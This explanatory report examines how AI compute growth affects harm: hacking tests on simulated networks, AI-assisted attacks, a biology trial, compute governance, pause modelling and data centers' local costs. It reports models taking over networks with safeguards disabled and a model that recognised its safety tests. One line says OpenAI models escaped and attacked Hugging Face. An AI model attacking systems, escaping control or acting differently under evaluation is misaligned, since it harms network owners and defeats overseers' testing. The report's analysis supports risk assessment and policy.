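Gan's model assumes that more capable AI is more dangerous, and there is direct evidence of this for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, lets AI models attack simulated company networks.

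In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon took over the network too. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI increasingly sees hacking ability as a by-product of general improvements in programming and working independently. Extra compute that makes a lab's models better in general therefore probably makes them better at hacking, even if the lab isn't trying to do that.

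AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive said, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

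The table takes the number of successful runs from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Successful runs on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
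| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models started without any passwords and had to gain control of the company's research systems. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The summary in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the models ran with their hacking safeguards disabled. The network had automatic protection but no security staff to notice and respond to an intruder, and AISI had turned off some of Windows' defenses. A router error also let the models reach internal machines directly, when they should have had to break into other machines first.

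Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization or avoid a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Tests by the security company Irregular support his caution. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting weaknesses but about equally good at evading detection (52% against 51%), and that its attacks failed against fully hardened targets.

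In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models can do with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its earlier estimate of eight, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a company that reviews its defenses once a year would face models that can handle tasks almost six times as long as at its last review.

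### Attacks in autumn 2026

On November 24, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in real cyberattacks that used AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers combine hacking software with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to other models. The software, which security testers originally designed to check their clients' defenses, directs AI agents through an attack.

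AI made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers no new abilities. Earlier in November, its chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of "an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents" because attackers could now exploit old weaknesses on a much larger scale, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*.

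The rise in Britain is harder to measure. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, of which 337 needed its help and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Those figures end just before the rise began.

Japan's privacy regulator requires companies to report leaks of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. *Double Trouble* counts 2,094 reports of unauthorized access between April 1 and October 16, 2026, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous financial year. Of the 2,094, 830 came in the first 16 days of October. elbalad.news' *تصاعد في الهجمات السيبرانية يطال بيانات شخصية لنحو 260 مليون شخص* gives 303 for all of September, so the daily rate in early October was about five times September's.

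Another Japanese count shows a much smaller rise. *Surging Cyberattacks Target Data of Smaller Japanese Companies* reports that the market research firm MM Research Institute found 454 leaks from cyberattacks between January and September, up 49% from the year before. The firm found only 31 more by October 13, a daily rate about 40% higher than in the first nine months. The two sources may count different things. For example, one attack on a cloud provider can make many of its customers file reports, so the regulator's figure would rise by more than the number of attacks. Both counts show a rise, but the fivefold jump probably exaggerates it.

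Neither count shows how many of the attacks used AI. *Double Trouble* says only that many are thought to have. Other causes, such as a weakness in one popular product, could have contributed.

The timing fits the idea that attackers' abilities follow the frontier with a delay. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months on hacking, so attackers would get an open-weight model about as capable as Mythos Preview around October or November. The rise began somewhat earlier, in September, but criminals who buy resold access to closed models don't have to wait. If the same delay applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, open-weight models will reach its level around the middle of 2027. Haigh also expects this to happen during 2027, according to Diario TI. A buildout that brings forward the next frontier model would then also let anyone download a similar one sooner.

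### The biology trial

The evidence that more capable AI leads to biological weapons is much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices were given a core set of tasks in a real laboratory, some with access to AI models and the others with only the internet. The share who completed the tasks did not differ significantly between the groups, at 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without.

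Those percentages mean that about four people succeeded in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones are far more capable.

The UK government drew a different conclusion from AISI's own research in December 2025. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, an announcement from the department that runs AISI, states that AI systems outperform researchers with PhDs on tests of scientific knowledge and help non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously couldn't do. The trial doesn't contradict the claim about knowledge, because a model can outscore experts on those tests and still be unable to show a beginner what they did wrong in the lab.

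An AI agent can carry out a whole hacking attack on a computer, find out within seconds whether a step worked, and try again. Biological work requires equipment, materials and hands-on skill, and a result may take days. More compute does little to speed up those parts of the work, so better models could take much longer to cause harm through biology than through hacking, even if they keep improving at the same rate.

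### Do institutions set the pace?

Some researchers think this kind of obstacle is typical. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast it transforms society. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find faster ways to test. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without acting on their own, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025).

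On this view, doubling the world's AI chips would not double the speed of AI's effects, because companies, courts and hospitals already have more AI capability than they can absorb. The argument is strongest for harms that depend on people adopting AI. Employers have to reorganize work around AI before it replaces many people, and students have to rely on it before they lose skills.

Kapoor and colleagues are also skeptical that AI will soon automate AI research. They see "a growing chasm" between open-ended tasks and tasks where success is easy to check, on which AI has improved rapidly. When they had frontier agents try to do research on their own, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. If that gap persists, the takeoff in Gan's model may start later than its assumptions suggest, however many chips labs buy. But the tests cover only the models available at the time,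 and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat them as models improve.

Cyberattacks are the main exception to the idea that slow adoption delays harm from AI, because attackers don't need an institution to adopt the technology. A hospital may take years to approve an AI system for diagnosing patients, but a criminal can download a model and use it the same day. Success at hacking is also easy to check, since an attacker knows whether they got in. An AI that escapes from its developers can also cause harm without society adopting it, as when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

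Slow institutions make the harm from hacking worse because they have to defend themselves against it. The NCSC wants organizations to fix weaknesses in exposed systems within hours and take old systems offline if they can't protect them. Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice is new. An organization that hasn't followed it for ten years is unlikely to catch up in the six months before an open-weight model matches the most advanced models.

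Kapoor and colleagues could accept much of this. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI. But they disagree with people who fear a faster buildout about what to do with compute. Those people want to slow the models so that defenders have time, while Kapoor and colleagues put more weight on helping defenders move faster.

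More compute can also help defenders, since the same models used to attack a network can find its weaknesses before attackers do. But defenders benefit only once someone repairs those weaknesses, which often means replacing equipment and interrupting services. Extra chips do little to speed up that work.

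## How the cost and scarcity of computing power can hold harm back

Labs need so many chips to build the best AI that the supply of chips and electricity limits how fast they can go. *AGI in a vulnerable world* (Bergal, 2020) describes a world without this limit, where progress depends mainly on clever software and ordinary people have plenty of computing power. A very large number of them might then be able to build dangerous AI before anyone knew how to build it safely. On this view, the expense of frontier AI and the size of its data centers help protect society.

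### Shortages limit the pace

In February 2026, the research firm Sightline Climate expected delays at 30 to 50% of the data center projects due that year. *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims, 2026) reports that American developers had promised at least 16 gigawatts across 140 projects but were building only about 5 gigawatts, although a site usually takes 12 to 18 months to build. For 2027, they had promised more than 25 gigawatts and were building less than 10. In 2025, 26% of 110 planned projects ran late and another 10% quietly changed their opening dates, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026).

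Grid equipment is a large part of the problem. *148 gigawatts announced, 12 running* (2026), an investor column on FXStreet, puts the wait for a large transformer at about two and a half years, so a $2 billion site can stand idle while it waits for a $40 million order. The United States imports more than 80% of its large transformers. Memory is scarce too, and Sims notes that diverting factories to AI has made PCs and game consoles more expensive. Martucci's *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (2026) reports that by September, shortages of skilled workers and opposition from residents were threatening even projects backed by the biggest technology companies.

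Queues for grid connections look even worse, but they are a poor measure of real construction. Raman (2026), in *Half of US data center pipeline is stalled*, puts requests in Texas at about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state grid's record demand. Data centers make up about 90% of that, and nobody will build most of what has been requested. Raman complains that utilities use such phantom demand to justify new power plants.

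Companies can also miss their building plans without slowing down. Nearly 6 gigawatts of data centers opened in 2025, a record, and Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites a Sightline analyst who said 2026 was on course to beat it. The world's AI computing power still grew 2.6 times in the year to late 2026. Shortages have kept companies from building as fast as they want, but some are finding ways around them. Google, for example, bought the energy company Intersect Power so that it would depend less on the grid.

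A shortage also doesn't necessarily slow the most dangerous work. A lab short of chips can limit customers' use to protect its research. It can also look for better methods, which may not take many chips to find. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically, unless governments set them at a tenth to a hundredth of what labs used to train frontier models that year. This seems to conflict with MIT FutureTech's finding that most efficiency gains came from methods that work best in large training runs. Both could be true if researchers can discover a method with few chips but need many to get its full benefit.

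### Few builders, and they are hard to hide

OpenAI wrote in February 2023 that artificial general intelligence would probably take so much compute that "the world will know who is working on it". Three months later, in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), it proposed an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites, and suggested that tracking compute and energy use could make inspections workable.

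*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says regulators favor controlling compute because they can detect it, keep it from particular buyers and count it. None of this is easy with a model's abilities or its training data, which are files that people can copy. But the paper also warns that existing rules assume the monitoring is technically feasible without showing that it is.

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a ten-year pause that would work by controlling chips. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explained the plan in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are useless in practice for training. Governments could enforce this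 because a single Dutch company makes all the most advanced machines for printing chips, and a single German company makes the optics inside them. Existing chips would need monitoring, but they would be easier to track because they are expensive and businesses report them to the tax authorities to claim deductions.

Cheating would also have to be enormous to matter. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. At the power draw of a standard Nvidia rack, that many chips use about 140 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is as much as 140,000 American homes. Fithian says the tools for checking what chips are doing are still immature, but he thinks they don't have to be perfect to catch a violation of that size.

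Methods for finding data centers would have to be much better to catch smaller ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how inspectors could stop AI models from doing forbidden research. They could scan the requests and answers on every chip they know about, but they would miss research in a secret data center. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors could be confident only if they monitored virtually all of the relevant clusters.

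Governments have the most control over sites on their own soil. In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommended that Congress make sure companies can build data centers in America and that the government prepare verification measures with China. Capacity rented abroad is harder to control because the owner, the customer and the chips can be in three different countries. America's new licensing rule for remote access is meant to close this gap, but it depends on foreign operators knowing and reporting who their customers are.

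### How the barrier wears down

The number of chips needed to train a model with a given ability falls every year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today and methods become three times as efficient each year, a follower would need about 33,000 chips after one year, 11,000 after two and 1,000 after a little over four, even if the chips never improved. MIRI estimates that efficiency improves faster, by 16 to 60 times a year, when labs are matching an ability that another lab has already shown. This rate is more relevant for followers, and it would cut the requirement to 1,000 chips in 14 to 20 months.

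A limit meant to catch a particular danger would therefore have to fall every year, and it would cover more and more ordinary companies. In the same 2023 statement that proposed inspections, OpenAI acknowledged that the cost of building superintelligence was falling each year and the number of builders was rising rapidly, so stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime".

Open-weight models lower the cost barrier faster, because people can download them without paying for the training. The best of them trail the frontier by about three to seven months. Once they match a given frontier capability, a user has to pay only to run the model. Breaking into the British government's hardest test network with GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of $168.

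Compute could still be an obstacle if models need a lot of it to perform well. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that if labs get more of a model's ability from the compute used to run it, open-weight models become somewhat less important. A criminal could download the model for free but could not afford to run it well. Given the $168 cost, this protection seems weak for hacking at the moment. The same trend would weaken rules that count only training compute, because users could make a model under the limit more capable by spending more to run it.

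### The compute overhang argument

If the supply of chips limits AI progress, stopping AI research while factories keep making chips could cause trouble later by creating a compute overhang, or computing power that nobody is yet using for AI. Capability could then jump when someone starts using it.

Suppose labs train a new model every six months and computing power doubles in the same time. Each model gets twice as much compute as the last, and people have six months to find its faults before the next one. If every lab stopped training for two years while factories kept making chips, the next model could use 16 times as much compute as the last, and society would never have seen the models that would have come in between.

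OpenAI used this argument in February 2023 to defend moving quickly. Many people at the company thought the safest scenario was one in which artificial general intelligence arrived soon and the takeoff to much more powerful systems was slow. They expected an early arrival to make a slower takeoff more likely, partly because there would be less of a compute overhang, and to make it easier for labs to coordinate.

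A month later, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, hardly anyone in a later debate among people worried about AI defended such a short pause, partly because of the overhang. A short pause would hardly slow the discovery of new methods and would not slow hardware progress at all, so labs would catch up all at once afterward.

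Labs can't turn extra chips into a better model immediately, because they have to do the research first. Gan's model of takeoff, in which research speed rises with the square root of compute, is more realistic. The figures below are new calculations from its equations, except for the 18 months without a pause. The new calculations are for a scenario in which labs pause at the start of the takeoff and then race.

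| Case | Length of the takeoff after the pause | Months until AI surpasses human scientists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No pause | 18 months | 18 |
| 12-month pause, chips keep growing | 11.2 months | 23.2 |
| 24-month pause, chips keep growing | 6.5 months | 30.5 |
| 24-month pause, chips frozen too | 18 months | 42 |

The two-year pause squeezes 18 months of change into 6.5 months, so it delays the end of that change by only about a year. People get more time in total but less experience with the systems along the way, and the argument depends on which matters more. Experience is very useful to a hospital that needs to find out how attackers use AI, while extra time helps more with slow jobs such as replacing old computer systems or passing laws.

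*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* calculates that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from 75% to about 70%, even if nobody learns anything about safety in the meantime. Labs wait while their models are still fairly harmless, then spend less time with the dangerous ones because they have more chips. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the chance, because labs would be waiting with a dangerous model already in use.

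This result assumes that the danger of building a stronger model depends on the size of the improvement, not its speed. People who worry about an overhang reject that assumption. If a rushed improvement is more dangerous than a slow one of the same size, an early pause could make things worse. The AI Futures Project, which favors a pause, also warns that unused compute could cause a very fast takeoff when an agreement ends. Nobody has measured how much speed adds to the danger.

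### Replies to the argument

The simplest reply is to stop building chips as well. *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing AI, describes an ideal pause that would also halt the construction of more hardware. As the last row of the table shows, if the stock of chips stops growing during the pause, there is no overhang, and the takeoff afterwards lasts as long as it would have without the pause. A long pause that let the buildout continue would create an overhang and shorten the takeoff. Gan's agreements between countries also become harder to keep as compute grows.

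The buildout therefore doesn't fit the argument OpenAI used in 2023, which was a reason to use existing chips before many more existed, but not to build more. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* makes this objection to Altman, the head of OpenAI, who went on to seek far more chips. OpenAI's February 2023 statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, had even suggested that the most advanced labs might one day agree to limit the growth of compute for new models.

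Building computing power steadily doesn't remove the overhang either. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, argues that training a model may take far more hardware than running it, so the same chips could run huge numbers of copies once training ends. The page also argues that intelligence may have thresholds. Human intelligence evolved gradually, but then it changed the world too fast for other animals to adapt. A gradual increase in compute could still produce a sudden change.

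In its safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind assumes that general abilities will grow fairly smoothly with compute, research effort and data, as they mostly have so far. If it is right, a steady buildout gives people some warning. But the company also counts a drastic enough acceleration as a jump rather than smooth growth, and it sees strong arguments that development could speed up rapidly.

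The overhang argument has also weakened somewhat since 2023 because AI companies now buy these chips specifically for AI. If governments banned new training for years, companies would have less reason to order chips, so hardware might not keep growing as it did in the sketch. But they would still need chips to serve customers, and could return many of those chips to training when the ban ended. Overhang is therefore a good reason to oppose a short pause that leaves chip production alone, but a weak reason to oppose limits on the buildout.

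### Compute for defense and safety

Computing power can also limit harm directly if people use it for protection, such as finding weaknesses in their own networks before attackers do. If a simulated attack costs a few hundred dollars in computing time, even a small hospital could afford one, though it might not be able to afford the staff to fix the weaknesses it finds.

Expensive training can also give defenders a head start, because the few labs able to build the strongest model can let defenders use it first. The head start lasts until an open-weight model catches up. But a lab can't give defenders a version that is useful only for defense. In June 2026, the Trump administration said that Anthropic's Fable model could come back online once the company blocked a way around its safeguards. Mowshowitz replied in *AI #173* that this was impossible without crippling the model, because an AI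 that is good at writing secure code can also break insecure code.

Extra compute is a danger in the overhang argument, but safety research needs compute too, and growing compute lets a lab do more of it without falling further behind. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compute quadruples in a year, so a lab that starts its takeoff a year late can follow the original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half. If the lab put all its compute into safety research during the first year and most of it after that, the chance of catastrophe would be 2%, compared with 75% at full speed.

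Customers would get nothing for 30 months, which no real lab could afford. In a less extreme version, the lab spends 7.5 months on safety alone and then divides its compute among research, safety and customers. The chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose about 4% of the value they would have received over five years.

These figures all assume that safety research is about as productive as the AI Futures Project's scenario implies, and nobody knows whether it is. If safety research achieved nothing, rules that reserve compute for safety and customers would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because they would only prolong the time with dangerous models.

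It is more doubtful that labs would use the compute this way. OpenAI never gave its team for controlling superintelligence the compute it had promised. Fortune (2024) reported that the company disbanded the team of about 25 people less than a year after announcing it. Labs have far more compute now, but the White House Accord sets no minimum share for safety.

### Pressure to use what companies have built

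The high cost of equipment discourages companies and keeps AI scarce only until they have paid it. After that, the same expense gives them a reason to sell AI cheaply and widely. In the earlier example of a company that spends $200 billion on equipment, wear and the return that investors require cost about $53 billion a year whether or not anyone uses it. Each idle month therefore wastes about $4.4 billion, and the company gains from any customer who pays more than the running costs.

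The labs also need the money. IEEE ComSoc's *AI is more than a bubble; it's a data center debt bomb* (2025) cites a Financial Times estimate that OpenAI spent more than $12.4 billion running its models in Microsoft's data centers over seven quarters, while its implied revenue was at least $6.8 billion. The true revenue could be higher, but a lab in this position would find it hard to hold back a finished model for six months.

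Labs sometimes hold back. Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. Safety testers then told the company that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, partly because it recognized about half of the tests, and OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez blames competition from rivals. The cost of idle chips would add to that pressure, and outsiders can't tell the two influences apart. However, OpenAI's chips stayed in use during the slowdown, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, which concluded that the compute "moved rather than stopped".

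Owners of expensive chips also have a reason to lobby against rules that would leave the chips unused. Altman and Zuckerberg were already warning Washington about China in 2017 and 2018, long before the buildout, so sunk costs can't be the only cause of such lobbying, but much more money is at stake now. Lenders, pension funds and electricity companies also lose money if data centers stand empty, and a government that fears a market crash may be reluctant to order a pause. A limit on compute would therefore probably be easier to pass before companies build the next round of data centers than after.

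## What data centers do to the places that host them

Owners of data centers also face pressure from people who live nearby, who mostly worry about their electricity bills, air and water, and would worry just as much if the computers weren't used for AI. Some of the harm depends only on how much companies build, so a slower buildout would only delay it. The rest comes from building data centers faster than the power plants and transmission lines that supply them, which usually take years longer to build.

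### How much electricity they use

The world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA. That was 17% more than the year before, and use by AI data centers alone rose 50%. The IEA expects the total to reach about 950 TWh in 2030.

*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2026) estimates that American data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. It projects 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8%, with a range from 521 to 843 TWh. The largest single uncertainty is how busy the chips will be. If chips that serve customers are busier, and use more power while idle, than the report assumes, the 2030 figure rises by a fifth.

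The Berkeley forecast by Smith and colleagues implies that data centers will add 457 TWh of demand in six years. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that all American electricity use will grow by a little over 420 TWh in five years. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile. Smith and colleagues start from the chips that companies plan to buy and don't consider whether the grid can power them, while the IEA expects shortages to hold back the fastest growth. The Berkeley figure is therefore closer to what companies want than to what they will get by 2030.

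Demand also falls unevenly within countries, which national shares don't show. Data centers already use over 20% of Virginia's electricity. In Texas, the 371 announced projects would need 33 to 38 gigawatts at every hour of the summer, while all other demand on the grid ranges from 35 to 85 gigawatts.

### Why a big customer can raise or lower other people's bills

An electricity bill covers power lines and other equipment as well as the electricity itself. The equipment costs about the same however much electricity flows through it, so its cost per kilowatt-hour falls when sales rise. The electricity gets more expensive when demand rises, because grid operators have to turn on costlier power plants.

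In this invented example, all customers pay the same rate. A utility has equipment costs of $800 million a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so equipment costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The utility buys the power for 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, so customers pay 12 cents. Then a data center asks for another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

| What happens | Equipment cost per kWh | Power cost per kWh | Price per kWh |
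| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the data center | 8 cents | 4 cents | 12 cents |
| The grid has room to spare | 6.7 cents | 4 cents | 10.7 cents |
| The grid has room, but power becomes scarce | 6.7 cents | 6 cents | 12.7 cents |
| The utility needs new equipment costing $400 million a year | 10 cents | 4 cents | 14 cents |
| The utility builds the equipment, but the data center never opens | 12 cents | 4 cents | 16 cents |

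If the price of power stays the same, the other customers gain as long as the new equipment costs less than the $160 million a year that the data center would pay toward equipment at the old rate. Regulators can also charge the data center for everything built for it. In the fourth case, if the data center paid the whole $400 million and nothing toward the older equipment, everyone else would pay 12 cents.

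### What has happened to bills

Until 2024, most American grids seem to have had spare capacity. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that data centers lowered household electricity rates by about 6% between 2019 and 2024. Data centers tend to go where electricity is already cheap, which could produce the same pattern. To account for this, the study uses the interstate highways that the government planned in 1947, which attract data centers because fiber-optic cables run along them but should have no other connection to electricity prices.

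The 6% is probably too high. It applies an estimate for the whole decade from 2015. Their estimate for 2019 to 2024 alone is half as large and would imply a fall of about 3%. When they compared each state with itself over time, they found almost no effect. Two of the three researchers work for the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund. Still, none of their main estimates shows data centers raising rates in that period. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of turbines and transformers could reverse the result.

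Data centers seem to have raised wholesale power prices on the grid run by PJM, which serves all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. According to the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, the company that independently monitors PJM's markets, wholesale power cost $116.53 per megawatt-hour in the first seven months of 2026, up 46% from a year earlier. Without data centers, it would have cost $106.05. The difference is about one cent per kilowatt-hour, equal to a little over a quarter of the increase.

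Data centers had this effect through the capacity market, in which PJM pays power plants to commit to being available in a future year. PJM buys enough capacity to cover the demand it forecasts, so a data center can raise bills before it is built. In the December 2025 auction, data centers accounted for $6.5 billion of the $16.4 billion cost, including $6.2 billion for data centers not yet built, Utility Dive reports. If many of them never open, PJM's customers will have paid for an outcome close to the one in the last row of the table.

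The one-cent figure leaves out any effect of data centers on transmission or on the price of the energy itself (Utility Dive, 2026). But PJM also caused some of the rise in energy prices. Penalty prices for overloaded lines accounted for 45% of the increase in the first half of 2026. PJM often triggered these penalties by lowering the official limits on its own lines, and Monitoring Analytics considers about 94% of the penalties triggered this way incorrect.

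High prices would normally attract new power plants, which would bring prices back down. PJM expects its summer peak demand to grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 by 2030. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), written for New Jersey's utility regulator, argues that obstacles outside the market stop companies from adding supply that fast. In the meantime, customers pay more to the owners of existing plants. A faster buildout makes this part of the harm worse, because building the same data centers over more years would leave time to add the supply.

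Data centers may also raise household electricity bills in Texas. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, simulated the effect of building all 38.9 gigawatts of announced projects by 2030. Household electricity would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour in summer, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. The estimate ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents across five years of weather. About two-thirds of the increase comes from higher wholesale prices and a third from charges for new transmission lines.

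Making data centers pay for their own lines would therefore address only the smaller part of the problem. The new federal permitting law also makes them pay for power plants, which could help more if the plants open when the data centers do. In the simulation, building only half the announced projects would still cause more than 60% of the rise in wholesale prices.

The total cost depends heavily on whether transmission lines are ready when data centers open. If Texas could add lines along with new plants, serving the data centers would take about $4.5 billion of investment a year. With only batteries and power plants, and gas plants limited to existing sites, it would take $16.7 billion. A state that lets data centers open before the lines are ready faces a cost closer to the second figure. Texas could avoid most of that cost by building gas plants beside the data centers, which would also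 cut the increase for households to 0.92 cents, but those plants would release exhaust near the people who live there.

### Gas turbines around Memphis

Elon Musk's lab, xAI, generated its own electricity in Memphis, Tennessee, because it wanted power sooner than the grid could provide it. It announced its first data center there, Colossus 1, in June 2024. The site is beside Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood. Within months, residents and campaigners found that the data center was running on 35 gas turbines without permits, according to Earthjustice, an environmental law group that is now suing the company. The county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025.

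Nitrogen dioxide rose sharply near the site, but satellite readings showed no significant change in fine airborne particles, which cause heart and lung disease. The city's tests found no dangerous pollution, although critics questioned its methods, according to 512 Pixels' *'Memphis Community Against Pollution' Launching Air Quality Tests*.

For its second data center, Colossus 2, xAI put turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP sued in April 2026, alleging that the company installed 27 turbines between August and December 2025 without the required permits. xAI replied that the turbines were exempt because they sat on trailers and were therefore mobile. On October 30 a federal judge rejected that argument and let the case continue, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). The NAACP estimates in its complaint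 that the turbines could emit 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides and 180 tons of fine particles a year, but the court has not yet tested those figures.

Mississippi issued xAI a permit for a permanent plant in March, a week after a company official discussed the project at the White House (Wittenberg (2026), in *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*). By July the site had 59 turbines. In August the company promised to replace the unpermitted ones with a larger permitted plant, which could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026).

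A study cited by the NAACP estimates that the permanent plant's 41 turbines would do $30–44 million of damage to people's health each year. A fine equal to a year of that damage would hardly change the plans of SpaceX, which owns xAI, because it would be less than 0.02% of what SpaceX plans to spend on its Tennessee data centers in 2027. Leaving its chips idle while it waits for a permit would cost the company far more. The NAACP says that by skipping the permit, the company also avoided installing the best available pollution controls. A slower project could have used the same amount of electricity with less pollution.

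Other developers are making similar plans. The IEA expects gas plants at data centers to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States. That is 30 to 55 times the capacity of the 27 turbines in the complaint. Satellite images show that developers had started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the planned sites. Such plants are also an inefficient shortcut. A developer has to install 30 to 70% more capacity than the data center needs to keep the power reliable when turbines fail or need repairs, and the wait for some large turbines is now over five years.

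### Water

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, and how much water it needs depends on how it releases that heat outdoors.

Evaporative cooling removes heat by evaporating water. Evaporating a liter absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, so removing a kilowatt-hour of heat (3.6 megajoules) takes about 1.5 liters. A data center that runs at 100 megawatts and cools itself entirely this way would evaporate about 3.6 million liters (950,000 gallons) a day. It would also have to drain some water regularly to stop minerals from building up.

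Dry cooling blows air over sealed pipes, as a car radiator does, and consumes almost no water. But it needs more electricity, especially on hot days, when electricity demand is highest. Many operators combine dry and evaporative cooling and use water only in hot weather, which lowers yearly water use but concentrates it in the months when water may be scarcest. The liquid that flows past the chips stays inside the building and doesn't determine how much water the site consumes.

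In November, Kansas voters passed a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). By the calculation above, that limit allows about 10 megawatts of fully evaporative cooling, which rules out nearly every AI data center cooled that way. A much larger data center could still be built with dry cooling, but it would put a heavier load on the grid. Water use grows with the size of the buildout and depends on the local climate. Building more slowly would help mainly by giving a town time to choose the cooling method.

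### Emissions and the savings claimed for AI

The IEA expects data centers' emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, about 2% of emissions from global electricity generation. It also estimates that known uses of AI, such as running factories more efficiently, could save 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, or 3% of global final energy consumption. That is nearly four times the electricity it expects data centers to use in 2030.

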